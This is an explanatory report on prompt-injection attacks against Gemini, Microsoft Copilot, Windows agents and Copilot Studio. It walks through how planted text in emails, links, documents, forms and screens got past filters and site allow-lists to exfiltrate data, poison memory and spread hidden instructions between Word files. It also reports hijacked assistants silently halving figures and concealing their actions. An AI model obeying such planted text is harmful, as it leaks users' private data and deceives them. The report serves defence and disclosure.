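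He also got Gemini to do two things that the invitations had failed to make it do. It saved the false fact that the user's name was Danny to its long-term memory, and it scheduled a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 p.m. The wrong name is harmless, but Gemini's memory is tied to the user's account, so anything an attacker saves there through a phone can also affect Gemini on the user's computer or smart speaker.

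Google told SafeBreach on November 14, 2025 that improvements to its content classifier had dealt with both the notification injections and the permission-check bypass. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the fix runs on Google's servers, so users don't have to install an update, and that there is no evidence that anyone has used the technique in a real attack. Users can block this route altogether by disconnecting the Utilities app in Gemini's settings or withdrawing the Google app's permission to read notifications.

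The 2025 study had warned about assistants that process incoming messages without being asked, such as Apple's notification summaries. An attack on such a feature would not require the victim to ask the assistant anything. The researchers did not test such an attack, and Yair's attack on Gemini still depended on the user asking about notifications.

### A calendar theft without a second agent

In January 2026, the security company Miggo described another attack on Gemini through an invitation, this time with the planted text in the event's description. When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini gave a harmless answer, but it also summarised their meetings, including private ones, in the description of a new calendar event. The attacker could then read the summary there, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*. The attacker had to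 be able to see the new event, which Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) reports would have been possible in many enterprise calendars.

By then, Google used a separate model to screen for malicious prompts. *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (Çıtak, 2026) explains that the planted text got past this model because the instructions looked safe. A user might well ask Gemini to summarise the day's meetings or create an event. The harm came from combining those requests for someone other than the user, which a filter cannot recognise from the wording alone.

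This was tool misuse, in the 2025 study's terms. The attack did not need the Home agent, another app or a suspicious web address, so Google's defences against those did not stop it. The calendar alone met all three of Willison's conditions, because a new event could carry the data out. Google had also promised to use confirmations more broadly for risky operations on Workspace data (its mail, calendar and documents). Miggo's attack created the event without asking the user, so the confirmations apparently did not cover that action, although creating an event can disclose as much as sending an email. Google confirmed the flaw and had fixed it by the time SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reported it on January 19.

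## How have researchers extracted data from Microsoft Copilot and kept control of it?

Miggo's attack on Gemini could use a calendar event to send stolen data out. Extracting data from Microsoft 365 Copilot was harder when Aim Security attacked it in early 2025, because Copilot could not send email on its own. Aim had to get the data out through the software that displayed Copilot's answers. Later attacks on Copilot mostly follow the same steps: the attacker's text gets in, Copilot gathers private data, and a flaw or feature elsewhere sends the data out. Some also leave an instruction that affects later conversations.

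### An email that waits for a question

Aim named its attack EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, retrace it from Aim's published account. The attacker only had to send a text-only email to someone whose employer used Copilot. Nothing happened when the email arrived. Later, the employee asked Copilot for routine help, such as a summary of recent mail or information about a project, and Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with relevant internal messages and files. The email instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive details in its context and write them into a web address in its answer.

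Three defences should have stopped this. The first was Microsoft's XPIA classifier, a filter that looks for planted instructions. Aim got past it by wording the email as a business request to the human recipient. Aim also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, so the employee had no sign that an outsider's message had influenced it.

The second defence removed outside links from Copilot's answers. Chatbots format their answers in Markdown, a notation that the app turns into headings, links and pictures. Microsoft's filter caught the usual notation for a link but missed a less common one. The employee would still have had to click a link, so Aim used the less common notation for a picture instead. The app loaded the picture automatically by requesting its address, which contained the data.

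The third defence was a content security policy, which lists the sites from which a web page may load images and other material. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch an outside address on request. The employee's browser therefore contacted the Teams service, which then contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the data.

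Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to click on anything the attacker sent. The attack still depends on the employee asking Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email, which a regular user will probably do eventually. Reddy and Gujral also describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from an AI system in production. That claim appears to conflict with earlier work by Johann Rehberger, whose delayed trigger featured in the attacks on Gemini. In 2023, he reported a way to extract data from Microsoft's Bing Chat through an image address.

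Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, about four months after Aim reported it, and customers did not have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral class the flaw as critical. It became public in June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in a public register of software flaws. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

### Links that write the user's request

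A link can start an attack immediately, whereas an email has no effect until Copilot retrieves it. Many chatbots accept a question as part of a web address, so anyone can make a link that opens the chatbot with the question already filled in. This feature is useful for sharing prompts, but Varonis, a data-security software company, used it against Copilot in three attacks that it published in 2026.

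Varonis' *Reprompt* describes the first attack, which worked on consumer Copilot, also known as Copilot Personal. The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's real Copilot site, which opened in the victim's logged-in session and ran the attacker's text as though the victim had typed it.

The Hacker News attributes Reprompt to the model's inability to distinguish a user's instructions from those that arrive in a request. This explains the later steps of the attack better than the first. When the victim clicked the link, Microsoft's web page put the attacker's text where the user's request normally goes. Even a model that ignored every instruction in emails and documents would have had reason to follow it. A web developer can largely prevent this first step by making the page wait for the user to read the text and press Enter.

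Copilot had safeguards against sending data to an outside server. It usually needed a good reason to open a web address, and it could remove sensitive details from the address before opening it. Varonis got round the first safeguard by presenting the request as a puzzle that the user needed help with. The second safeguard covered only the first attempt. When the researchers told Copilot to do everything twice, it removed a test phrase from the address the first time but sent the phrase intact the second time.

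Reprompt also let the attacker continue the conversation. Copilot treated the reply from the attacker's server as its next instruction, carried it out and returned for another. In the demonstration, the server asked in turn for the user's local time, the user's location, whatever Copilot had learned about the user, and a summary of their last conversation. A real attacker could choose each question based on the previous answer. Someone who inspected the original link would have seen only the first step. The exchange continued even if the victim closed the Copilot tab.

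Microsoft patched Reprompt in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Varonis did not say whether anyone else had used the attack, but it did say that Microsoft 365 Copilot was unaffected. That matters because Microsoft 365 Copilot can search every message and file that an employee has permission to open, while Reprompt took what consumer Copilot already held about one person and needed no connected apps.

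### Old web flaws as a way out

Five months later, Varonis reported that the same kind of link worked on the enterprise search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Taler (2026) writes in *SearchLeak* that this surprised the team, because enterprise products are supposed to have additional safeguards. The page's web address was meant to carry a search query, but the page passed that text to the model, which followed any instructions in it. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot searched mail, meetings and company files with the victim's permissions, and the attacker never had to log in.

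Getting the data out required two more flaws. In Taler's example, the link told Copilot to find an email and put its title into the address of a picture. Email titles can be worth stealing because some services put login codes in them. Microsoft had anticipated pictures in Copilot's answers and wrapped each finished answer in a block that made the browser treat it as plain text. But the browser began displaying the answer while Copilot was still producing it, so it requested the picture before the wrapping appeared.

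The content security policy would have blocked a request to the attacker's server, so the picture's address pointed to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was on the list of permitted sites. Bing lets users search with a picture by supplying its address, and Bing's server then fetches the picture. In this case the fetch sent a request to the attacker's server, with the email title in the address. Programmers call this server-side request forgery and have known about it for more than a decade. EchoLeak had used Teams in the same way a year earlier.

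Taler says the attack needed all three flaws. The attacker needed the injection to put a picture into the answer. Without the delay in the wrapping, the browser would have displayed harmless text, and without Bing, the policy would have blocked the request. Fixing any one of the flaws would therefore stop SearchLeak, but fixing only the wrapping or Bing would still let an attacker give Copilot instructions through a link. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and recorded it as CVE-2026-42824. It applied a fix on its servers in early June 2026, before Varonis published on June 15, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*. Taler reported no use of SearchLeak by criminals.

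In the autumn of 2025 Rehberger found another way to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, using its ability to display small web pages inside a chat. Microsoft removed ordinary pictures from these pages but not style sheets, which control how a page looks and can also load background pictures and fonts. The rules on where fonts could come from were looser than those for pictures. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, his account of a conference talk, describes a user who opens a shared Word document and types "hi there" to Copilot. Text planted in the document made Copilot find an email with the subject "The Code", create a web page and put the email's contents into the address of a font. The planted text also included an instruction to show the preview, so the user did not have to open it.

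Rehberger reported this exit on October 16, 2025, and Microsoft marked it as fixed on March 5, 2026, under CVE-2026-24299. While testing it, he found that the list of permitted sites depended on which page hosted Copilot, so Excel's list differed from SharePoint's. Some lists included test versions of Microsoft's sites and entries containing employees' user names. He concluded that nobody was controlling the lists tightly enough for Microsoft to depend on them. EchoLeak and SearchLeak support his conclusion, because both attacks used a permitted Microsoft service to reach a forbidden server.

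By Rehberger's account, Microsoft was the first company to acknowledge and address the data leak through images that he reported in 2023. Researchers have since extracted data using an unusual image syntax, an image that loaded too early and a font. Each time they found a new route, so the individual fixes may well have held, but a web page can request a URL in many ways.

Companies still have good reason to concentrate on limiting how data can leave. Microsoft 365 Copilot meets two of Willison's three conditions by default, and Rehberger argues that ordinary software can realistically control only the third, outside communication. Google and OpenAI have gone beyond lists of permitted sites by checking whether an address already appears in a search index. An address that an attacker has just made up to hold stolen data would not appear there. Rehberger did not think Copilot had a similar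 check, and he warned that small amounts of data can leak even with one.

### Instructions that stay in memory

Copilot, like Gemini, has a memory that an attacker can poison. In a February post about such attacks, Microsoft (2026) explained that this memory can hold a user's preferences, details of past projects and standing rules such as "always respond formally". In a June post, Microsoft (2026) said that memory allows an attack to unfold over time, whereas an attacker without access to it has to succeed in a single prompt. It added that defences are often weaker by the time the stored instruction takes effect, and that investigators find it harder to trace.

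Rehberger combined his font technique with an instruction stored in Copilot's memory. The attack began with a biography of Albert Einstein that contained planted text. When the user asked for a summary, Copilot gave a normal one and then asked whether the information had been helpful. If the user replied yes or no, Copilot saved the attacker's instruction to its memory. In later conversations, whenever the user pasted in a password or code, Copilot created a small web page with the secret in a font address, and the browser sent the secret to Rehberger's server.

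Microsoft told him it had fixed this lasting version on December 6, 2025, three months before it closed the font exit. He suspects that the December fix was further training and filters that blocked suspicious content. If so, it stopped the attack by keeping the instruction out of memory. Planted text could presumably still make Copilot send out data during the conversation in which Copilot first read it, until the March fix closed the font exit.

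A victim would have been unlikely to notice the change. Copilot displayed a small "Memory updated" label under the user's message, but the memory feature was on by default and, according to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, changes to memory produced no entries in the company's audit log. Rehberger also showed that planted text could delete memories, which would let an attacker remove the evidence.

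CoSnitch, the third of Varonis's link attacks, also involved memory. Varonis published the attack, which affected consumer Copilot, in August 2026. According to Varonis's *CoSnitch* (2026), a normal link containing a question only filled in the text box, and the user still had to press Enter. This would have prevented Reprompt's one-click start, but an undocumented addition to the address made the question run automatically. The researchers learned about the addition by repeatedly asking Copilot why a prompt could not run without the user, until its explanations became detailed enough to include the name of the setting they needed.

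Once the prompt ran, it could use any apps the victim had connected to Copilot, including Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar and OneDrive. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email that contained a password in plain text. It then sent data out by opening a web address, as it does when a user asks for a summary of a page, so the theft was hard for security software to distinguish from ordinary use. Unlike SearchLeak, this attack did not depend on a mistake in how the browser displayed an answer.

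Varonis describes CoSnitch as a one-click attack, but in its demonstration of memory poisoning, the victim asked Copilot to summarise a web page, and hidden text on the page made Copilot save an instruction. Logging out or changing passwords does not clear Copilot's memory, so the instruction would stay there until the victim found it in the settings and deleted it. In one example, the researchers used a stored instruction to make Copilot say that a known software flaw posed no risk.

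Microsoft received the report in December 2025 and released patches on August 18, 2026, taking about twice as long as it had for EchoLeak. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* lists the flaw as CVE-2026-24301, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. Microsoft made the changes on its servers and did not explain them. Varonis had seen no evidence of real attacks.

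People other than security researchers have nevertheless tried to poison assistants' memories through pre-filled links. In its February post, Microsoft reported numerous attempts to plant lasting recommendations in this way, with Copilot among the targets. The aim was to influence the advice an assistant later gave its user, which is a milder goal than stealing passwords. Microsoft based the finding on patterns it saw on the public web and signals from its security software. These are evidence of attempts, which do not always change what an assistant remembers.

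An attacker may also keep control by staying connected. In *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, Lahav (2026) demonstrated this with a malicious document that let a remote attacker type prompts into a user's Microsoft 365 Copilot session and read the full answers (CVE-2026-32193, severity 8.8).

### A Word document that copies its own instructions

In July 2026, Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, published an attack that spreads between Word documents. His blog post, En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), describes instructions that pass from one document to the next whenever Copilot uses an infected document as a source. The attack does not rely on Copilot's memory or on a channel for sending data out. In his example, an employee downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has compromised. The employee gives it to Copilot as a source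 for a financial report, and Copilot alters the report and hides a copy of the instructions in it. When a colleague uses that report as a source for another one, Copilot alters the new report and copies the instructions into it too.

The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) describes the two instructions in the test's planted text. The first was to halve every financial figure in the new document. The second was to copy the whole planted text into that document in small white letters, supposedly to keep track of sources and make the document easier to read. Copilot did both and mentioned neither to the user. A person can't see white text on a white page, but Word removes colour and font size before it sends a document's text to the model, so the model receives the hidden words like any others.

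Måløy then removed the original market analysis and attached only the infected first-quarter report. Copilot halved the figures in the second-quarter draft and added the instructions again. The source was now a document the company had produced itself, so advice to be careful with files from strangers would not have helped the second employee. An investigator who examined the second report would have found no link to the compromised website.

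An employee may not have to choose the infected file, because Copilot can find sources itself with Work IQ, the system that selects relevant material from a user's files and other work data. In one of Måløy's tests, Copilot searched OneDrive for a quarterly report and picked up the malicious analysis, although it was in a different folder from the other sources. Work IQ still has to select the file as relevant, so an attacker would want to write about a subject that the victim's company is likely to work on.

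The instructions spread only when someone uses Copilot to draft or edit a document and the infected file is among the sources. This makes the attack slower than a traditional computer worm, which copies itself without anyone's help. A report with all its figures halved would also look wrong to many readers, though a smaller change might not. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, notes that Microsoft has sold 30 million Copilot seats. This is not the number of people exposed, because Microsoft was still introducing the new editing feature at the time.

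Måløy calls his attack one of the first public demonstrations of a worm that spreads through documents in a mainstream office suite. Researchers had earlier demonstrated self-copying prompts in email assistants in a project called Morris II, and Nassi and colleagues had described a similar worm for Gemini without releasing one. Some job applicants have long used hidden white text to influence the software that screens them. Willison (2026) wrote that Måløy's attack was the first example he had seen of such text designed to copy itself.

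### Two fixes for the Word attack

Måløy reported the attack on March 6, 2026, and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on March 31. Microsoft released its first fix on April 3 in a new version of the editing feature. On April 9, Måløy verified that his original wording no longer worked, but he made the attack work again that day with a different instruction. Microsoft asked him to delay publication while it prepared a second fix, which moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5, on July 14. The next day he reproduced the whole attack, including the copying, on the even newer GPT-5.6. He published on July 28, 144 days after his report, and said that the attack still worked with every current fix in place. He withheld the full text of the instructions.

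Måløy argues that neither fix addressed the cause. The first blocked a particular wording, and the second replaced one model with another that still receives the user's request and the source documents as one sequence of text. He says a filter that uses a language model to look for malicious instructions has the same weakness, because it also has to process the attacker's text.

This explains how such a filter can fail, but it does not show that every defence must fail. A conventional program could detect white text on a white background, or remove it before a document reaches the model, without interpreting the words. That would stop the copy from hiding as it did in Måløy's demonstration. It would do less against instructions in visible text deep inside a long document, which few people read closely. Måløy's tests show that two fixes failed over four months, but his broader claim that blocking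 particular instructions will never solve the problem rests on his account of how the models work.

Microsoft, however, told The Register that it had addressed the researcher's findings, in a statement that Infobae's *Un malware oculto en Word puede engañar a la IA de Microsoft* (2026) reproduces in Spanish. The company said that it relies on safeguards at several points to block malicious instructions and keep Copilot on the user's task, and that it continues to strengthen them. It advised customers to install updates, use several layers of protection and treat content from unknown sources with caution.

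The two accounts are compatible if Microsoft meant the specific instructions Måløy had sent and he meant the method. Microsoft's statement did not address his report that the method still worked on July 28. The Hacker News reported that Microsoft acknowledges in its documentation that its filters for jailbreaks and planted instructions may not be available everywhere Copilot runs. In its June post about memory, Microsoft wrote that "Prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary" and recommended that conventional software control access to memory. The same reasoning would apply to Word, where the first fix failed once the wording changed.

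The Hacker News found no CVE number or separate Microsoft advisory for the attack when Måløy published his disclosure, and he reported no use of it against real companies. He said customers could reduce their exposure but not remove it. He advised them to check documents before giving them to Copilot and its output before sharing it. For this attack, that means looking for invisible text and comparing the figures with their original source.

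## What changes when the assistant can operate the computer itself?

In the attacks described so far, planted text could trigger only the functions that a developer had built into the assistant, such as editing a document or opening a link. An agent that operates the screen clicks and types where a person would, so it can use almost any program it can open, including programs not designed for AI agents. If an attacker takes control of the agent, the damage depends mainly on what the operating system lets it access.

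### Instructions on the screen

Agents of this kind usually work in a loop. Software takes a screenshot and sends it to the model along with the user's request. The model selects one action, such as clicking a button, typing a name or scrolling down. The software carries out the action and sends the model a new screenshot. This continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the user steps in. Microsoft's Copilot Actions is an agent of this general type, using what Microsoft calls "vision and advanced reasoning" to operate apps.

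Everything in the screenshot becomes part of the model's context. An attacker can plant an instruction in a file name, an advertisement, a photograph of a sign, or a chat message that pops up during another task. Opening a folder puts the file names on the screen, so the agent can read the attacker's instruction without opening the file. A filter that checks only the text of emails and documents would miss words inside an image. An attacker can also imitate the operating system, for instance with a web page that displays a fake Windows message and a button to press.

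A long task gives the attacker many chances, since the model receives a new picture of the screen at every step. StepJack, one of the attack methods that *Conartist* (2026) compares, breaks the attacker's goal into steps that each look harmless and steers the agent through them in turn. A check that judges each click separately could easily approve every step of such an attack. The study covers agents that call tools and agents that work through the screen, in web and operating-system tasks.

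Siri AI also reads the screen, but text planted there could trigger only the actions that apps offer through App Intents. AppFunctions set a similar limit on Android, although Gemini has also been able to open other apps through links.

### Microsoft's preview on Windows

Microsoft began releasing Copilot Actions to volunteer testers on November 17, 2025, according to its *Copilot on Windows* (2025). Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains that the setting behind it was off by default, that only an administrator could turn it on, and that doing so turned it on for every user of the device. The setting allowed Windows to create accounts and workspaces for agents and allowed apps such as Copilot to request access to files, but it contained no AI of its own.

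Microsoft warned of "data exfiltration or malware installation" and advised that only people who understood the security implications should turn the feature on, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature*. This is unusually frank for a product announcement, but it leaves the administrator of a home PC with a difficult judgement.

Each agent has its own standard Windows account and works in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session with its own desktop. The user can keep working while the agent clicks through apps in the background. The agent can ask for access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. It can also open folders that every account on the computer can open, and by default it can use any app installed for all users.

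Agents that integrate with Windows must be digitally signed by a trusted publisher, so that Microsoft can block malicious ones. The signature identifies who made the agent, but it doesn't prevent a legitimate agent from following instructions injected by an attacker.

Users can watch the agent work and take over at any time. Microsoft's published principles call for users to approve every request for their data and every action. In describing the preview, however, Microsoft says only that Copilot Actions "may request" approval for sensitive actions or important decisions. The principles also call for a tamper-evident log. Microsoft (2025) told administrators in November that they would be able to use the usual Windows event-log tools to observe what agent accounts did.

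### One hostile file in Downloads

Suppose a user downloads a supplier's price list in which an attacker has planted instructions, then asks Copilot Actions to copy the prices into a spreadsheet. When the agent opens the file, the instructions enter the model's context and the model follows them. This case is hypothetical, but it is based on the permissions Microsoft describes.

The agent's separate account prevents it from opening most of the user's profile, where programs commonly keep settings and saved logins. The account has no administrator rights, so the agent cannot freely change the system. Its separate desktop limits what it can see of the user's other work. A browser that the agent opens should start without the user's saved logins, although the user may sign in to a site so that the agent can complete a task there.

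The attacker can still do a lot of damage with the access that remains. When the preview began, the setting gave agents permission to read and change files in all six folders, and the only way to withdraw it was to turn the whole setting off. An agent following the instructions in the price list, which was in Downloads, could read a tax return in Documents or delete the family's photos from Pictures.

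In December 2025 Microsoft added a consent request and a settings page for each agent, where users can choose to always allow access, be asked every time or never allow it. This was a clear improvement, but each choice applies to all six folders. A user who agrees because the task requires Downloads may also be giving the agent access to Documents.

Copilot Actions can send email, so the agent could also send the tax return to the attacker. The separate account doesn't rule out malware either. An agent that can write to the Desktop can leave a malicious file there, and the user may later open it from their own account, which has wider permissions.

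A user watching the workspace might see the agent open a tax return and stop it, but people run agents in the background so that they don't have to watch. Event logs can help afterwards by separating the agent's actions from the user's, but they can't as easily separate the attacker's instructions from the user's, because the agent carries out both under the same account.

### Registered tools and containers

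Windows agents can also act without clicking, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. A developer builds a connector that offers particular functions, such as searching a folder, and registers it in a Windows directory where agents can find it. Since December 2025, preview versions of Windows have by default run these connectors inside the agent workspace and asked the user before letting an agent run them. Microsoft says a connector contained this way has its own identity and no direct access to the user's files unless the user grants it.

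A connector that can only search a calendar cannot delete photos, whatever the model outputs, but an agent with a mouse and keyboard has no comparable list of permitted functions. Connectors still don't stop prompt injection, because the results they return can contain planted text. Connectors are also becoming easier to reach. In April 2026 Microsoft began testing an optional feature that lets people start and monitor agents from the taskbar, including agents from other companies. Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms AI agents are still coming to the Windows 11 taskbar* (2026) reports that the feature runs on MCP.

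The larger change since the preview is Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced an early version in June. A developer lists the files and network destinations an agent may reach, and Windows enforces this policy. In the price-list example, a well-written policy could let the agent read Downloads and nothing else, and stop it from contacting an unfamiliar server. The planted text might still take control of the model, but the model could not change the policy.

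InfoQ (2026), citing a technical review, reported that Microsoft's documentation for the early version of MXC warned developers not to treat its policies as security boundaries yet, and that the filter for outgoing network traffic did not work. Without that filter, MXC could limit what an agent read but not where it sent the data. Microsoft released MXC for general use on October 7. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*, a French report, lists network access among the things developers can now restrict, which suggests that Microsoft has fixed the filter.

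MXC offers several kinds of container. Process containers are lightweight and suit agents that run code. Session containers suit agents that operate the screen, because each has its own account, desktop and clipboard. Microsoft is also experimenting with small virtual machines for riskier work, partly because research shows language models getting better at escaping weaker isolation.

Some of the new controls do not yet cover screen-operating agents. MXC can record the forbidden actions an agent attempts, either blocking them ("learning" mode) or allowing them ("permissive" mode), so that developers can work out which permissions the agent needs. According to Clubic, these records are available only for process containers on Windows. The first central controls for company administrators will also apply to process containers, and Millward (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*,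 reported two days after the release that Microsoft had promised them only "soon". For now, developers of screen-operating agents have to write a suitable policy without the records or the central controls.

Microsoft's next step does not seem to use these containers. At its Ignite conference in November 2026, the company announced that Copilot would soon be able to find, rename, copy and move files on some newer Windows PCs, but gave no release date. TecnoAndroid's *Copilot potrà spostare e rinominare i file del PC con un comando*, an Italian report, describes a demonstration in which Copilot moved eight analysts' reports from Downloads to a shared OneDrive folder. The file names did not show that these were analysts' reports, so Copilot opened and read the files. A hostile document in Downloads would therefore reach the model even if the user had only asked Copilot to tidy up.

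The permissions are tighter than in the first preview of Copilot Actions. Copilot asks before it touches the files, and the permission lasts for one conversation and cannot be made permanent. TecnoAndroid also describes a button for undoing the changes. Microsoft has not said whether the permission covers one folder or a whole drive, and had not connected MXC to these functions when TecnoAndroid wrote about them. Clubic's *Windows 11 : Copilot va bientôt pouvoir faire le ménage dans vos fichiers* also found that Microsoft had not explained how its existing protections would apply.

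Microsoft is merging consumer Copilot into its workplace product, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Cedes the Chatbot Race and Doubles Down on Enterprise*. The same assistant may soon sort someone's Downloads folder and search their employer's files.

### How often do agents follow planted text?

Accounts and containers limit what a hijacked agent can do, but how often an attacker can hijack one depends largely on the model. Several tests published in 2026 tried to measure this rate. They used models from different companies in controlled environments, so their results are not success rates for Copilot Actions on Windows.

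*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition to attack agents that operate a computer, call tools or write code. The 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and meet a test of concealment. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which most real attackers could not. About 3 percent of attempts (8,648) succeeded, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 percent.

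These figures combine the three kinds of agent, so the rate for operating a computer may be higher or lower. They also count attempts, including failed experiments, but an attacker needs only one version that works. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked on others 44 to 81 percent of the time. A model's family and training predicted its resistance better than its general ability did.

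*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports a more reassuring result for agents that operate a web browser. Saban hand-wrote attack templates based on techniques from earlier studies and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of 140 multi-step attacks worked, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.6 percent. By changing the system prompt, Saban showed that the resistance came from the models' training. Earlier studies had reported success rates of 42 to 98 percent. Saban attributes much of the difference to attack text that had been optimised automatically by trial and error, and notes that the highest figures mostly came from retired models and from the weakest model in each study.

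*BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured what happens when the attacker can keep revising the text. It tested seven agents on 1,024 browser tasks. The original injections worked on 0.49 to 4 percent of tasks, which broadly fits Saban's result. The attacker then had up to 64 attempts per task, changing the text in response to what the agent did. The success rate rose to 31 percent against Claude Sonnet 5, 65 percent against GPT-5.5, and between 79 and 95 percent against the other five agents.

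The fixed attacks also gave a misleading ranking of the agents. GPT-5.5 had the lowest hijacking rate of the seven under fixed attacks, but its rate was about twice Sonnet 5's once the attacks could adapt, so a company choosing between the two based on a fixed test would have picked the one that was easier to hijack.

The attacker's goal also made a large difference. Some attacks in *BrowseSafe++* only had to change the agent's answer, while others had to change something in an application, which is closer to deleting a file or sending a message. Adapted attacks of the second kind succeeded 8 percent of the time against Sonnet 5, 29 percent against GPT-5.5, and at least 59 percent against each of the other models.

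These browser results may not hold on desktops and phones, where agents use different apps and read local files. In Saban's tests, the two models that resisted all 140 of his multi-step browser attacks did much worse as coding agents, where handwritten instructions planted in skills (the packaged instructions an agent loads for a task) succeeded up to 100 percent of the time. He concludes that developers have hardened their models mainly for the browser, where attackers and researchers have concentrated their efforts.

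## Why do added data sources and permissions expose an enterprise to more attacks?

Most general assistants, like Microsoft 365 Copilot, cannot send email or submit web forms on their own, according to an article republished by SoylentNews. A company that builds its own agent often removes this obstacle to data theft. An agent that answers customers must be able to write to them, and an attacker who takes control of it can use the same function.

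Companies build such agents with products like Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. Salesforce is best known for customer relationship management (CRM) software, which stores customer and sales records. Copilot Studio requires no programming, so an employee in any department can describe an agent's job in ordinary language, connect the agent to company systems and publish it. Microsoft has said that more than 80 percent of Fortune 500 companies use agents built with tools that need little or no code, according to a statement from the security company Capsule in Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026).

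### What an attacker gains from each addition

The person who builds an agent decides what text it processes, what data it can look up, what it can do, whose account it uses and who can talk to it.

Contact forms, support tickets and shared mailboxes give an attacker somewhere to plant text. Companies set these up to receive messages from strangers, so the attacker doesn't need to know an employee's address or get past a setting that admits only known senders. What the attacker can steal depends on which data stores the assistant can read. Access to a customer database may expose the details of everyone who has ever bought something, rather than just the correspondence in one employee's inbox.

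If the agent can take actions, an attacker can use it to send data out of the enterprise or do other damage, such as changing a price or approving a refund. The agent's account limits what the attacker can do, because the agent can open only the files that its account can open.

An attacker can practise more easily if anyone can chat with the agent, because they can try a request, read the answer and try again. Repeated attempts of this kind sharply raised success rates in *BrowseSafe++*. An outsider who can't use an employee-only agent has to plant text somewhere and wait, usually without seeing what went wrong. Companies can also add their own instructions, skills or trained models, but these mainly affect how readily the model follows planted text.

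### An agent that answered any email

In 2025 the security company Zenity built a copy of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio. According to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, McKinsey had set up its agent so that any incoming email would start it. Zenity emailed instructions to its copy, which replied with customer data from Salesforce without any employee having to open the email or ask the agent a question.

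The test used a replica, so McKinsey's customers lost nothing. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2025) called Zenity's findings "sobering reading" for companies considering such agents, although its writer admits to being instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it within two months. Zenity wrote on the Cloud Security Alliance's website that the fix seemed to be mainly a filter that recognised the text Zenity had planted. A company could still build an agent that processed email from anyone, looked up customer records and replied.

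### ShareLeak

On November 24, 2025, Capsule found another way to attack agents built with Copilot Studio and named it ShareLeak. The attacker plants text through a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing files and lists within a company. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) and CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describe how the attack works.

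A company publishes a form and has an agent process the submissions. An attacker types malicious instructions into an ordinary field, such as the one for comments. Copilot Studio added the field's contents to the agent's instructions without checking or cleaning them. Capsule's text imitated a system prompt, and the model followed it instead of the real one. The agent looked up customers' names, addresses and phone numbers in the SharePoint lists it was connected to, then used Outlook to email them to an address the attacker controlled.

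Two safeguards failed in Capsule's test. Microsoft's safety system flagged the request as suspicious, but the email went out anyway. Data loss prevention software, which is supposed to stop sensitive information from leaving a company, did not react because the agent had permission to send mail through Outlook. ShareLeak sent the data out through the agent's mail function, which worked as its builder intended except that the attacker chose the recipient and contents. EchoLeak and SearchLeak needed more roundabout methods.

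Microsoft confirmed the flaw, CVE-2026-21520, on December 5 and patched it on its own servers on January 15, 2026, so customers did not have to do anything. STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026) lists the details behind its severity score of 7.5 out of 10: an attacker could exploit the flaw over the internet without a login or any action by a user. Microsoft rated the flaw critical on its own scale and knew of no real attacks.

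The score is based on an attacker being able to read data but not change it. That matches what Capsule demonstrated, but a hijacked agent with permission to edit the lists could presumably have edited them too. A single score for Copilot Studio cannot reflect what each customer has connected to it.

The public record of the flaw, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), appeared on January 22. Its one-sentence description mentions the exposure of sensitive information, but not forms, email or prompt injection. Until Capsule published the details on April 15, almost 12 weeks later, customers who saw the record had little indication of which agents to check for signs of an earlier theft.

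### Did data still leave after the patch?

VentureBeat and CSO Online report that data left during Capsule's testing even though Microsoft's safety system had flagged the request. Neither reports that Capsule repeated the attack after January 15, and Capsule described the flaw as patched in its launch statement. Claw Times, a news site that summarised the other reports, made the broader claim that Microsoft's patch "did not fully prevent data exfiltration". VentureBeat's headline can easily give the same impression.

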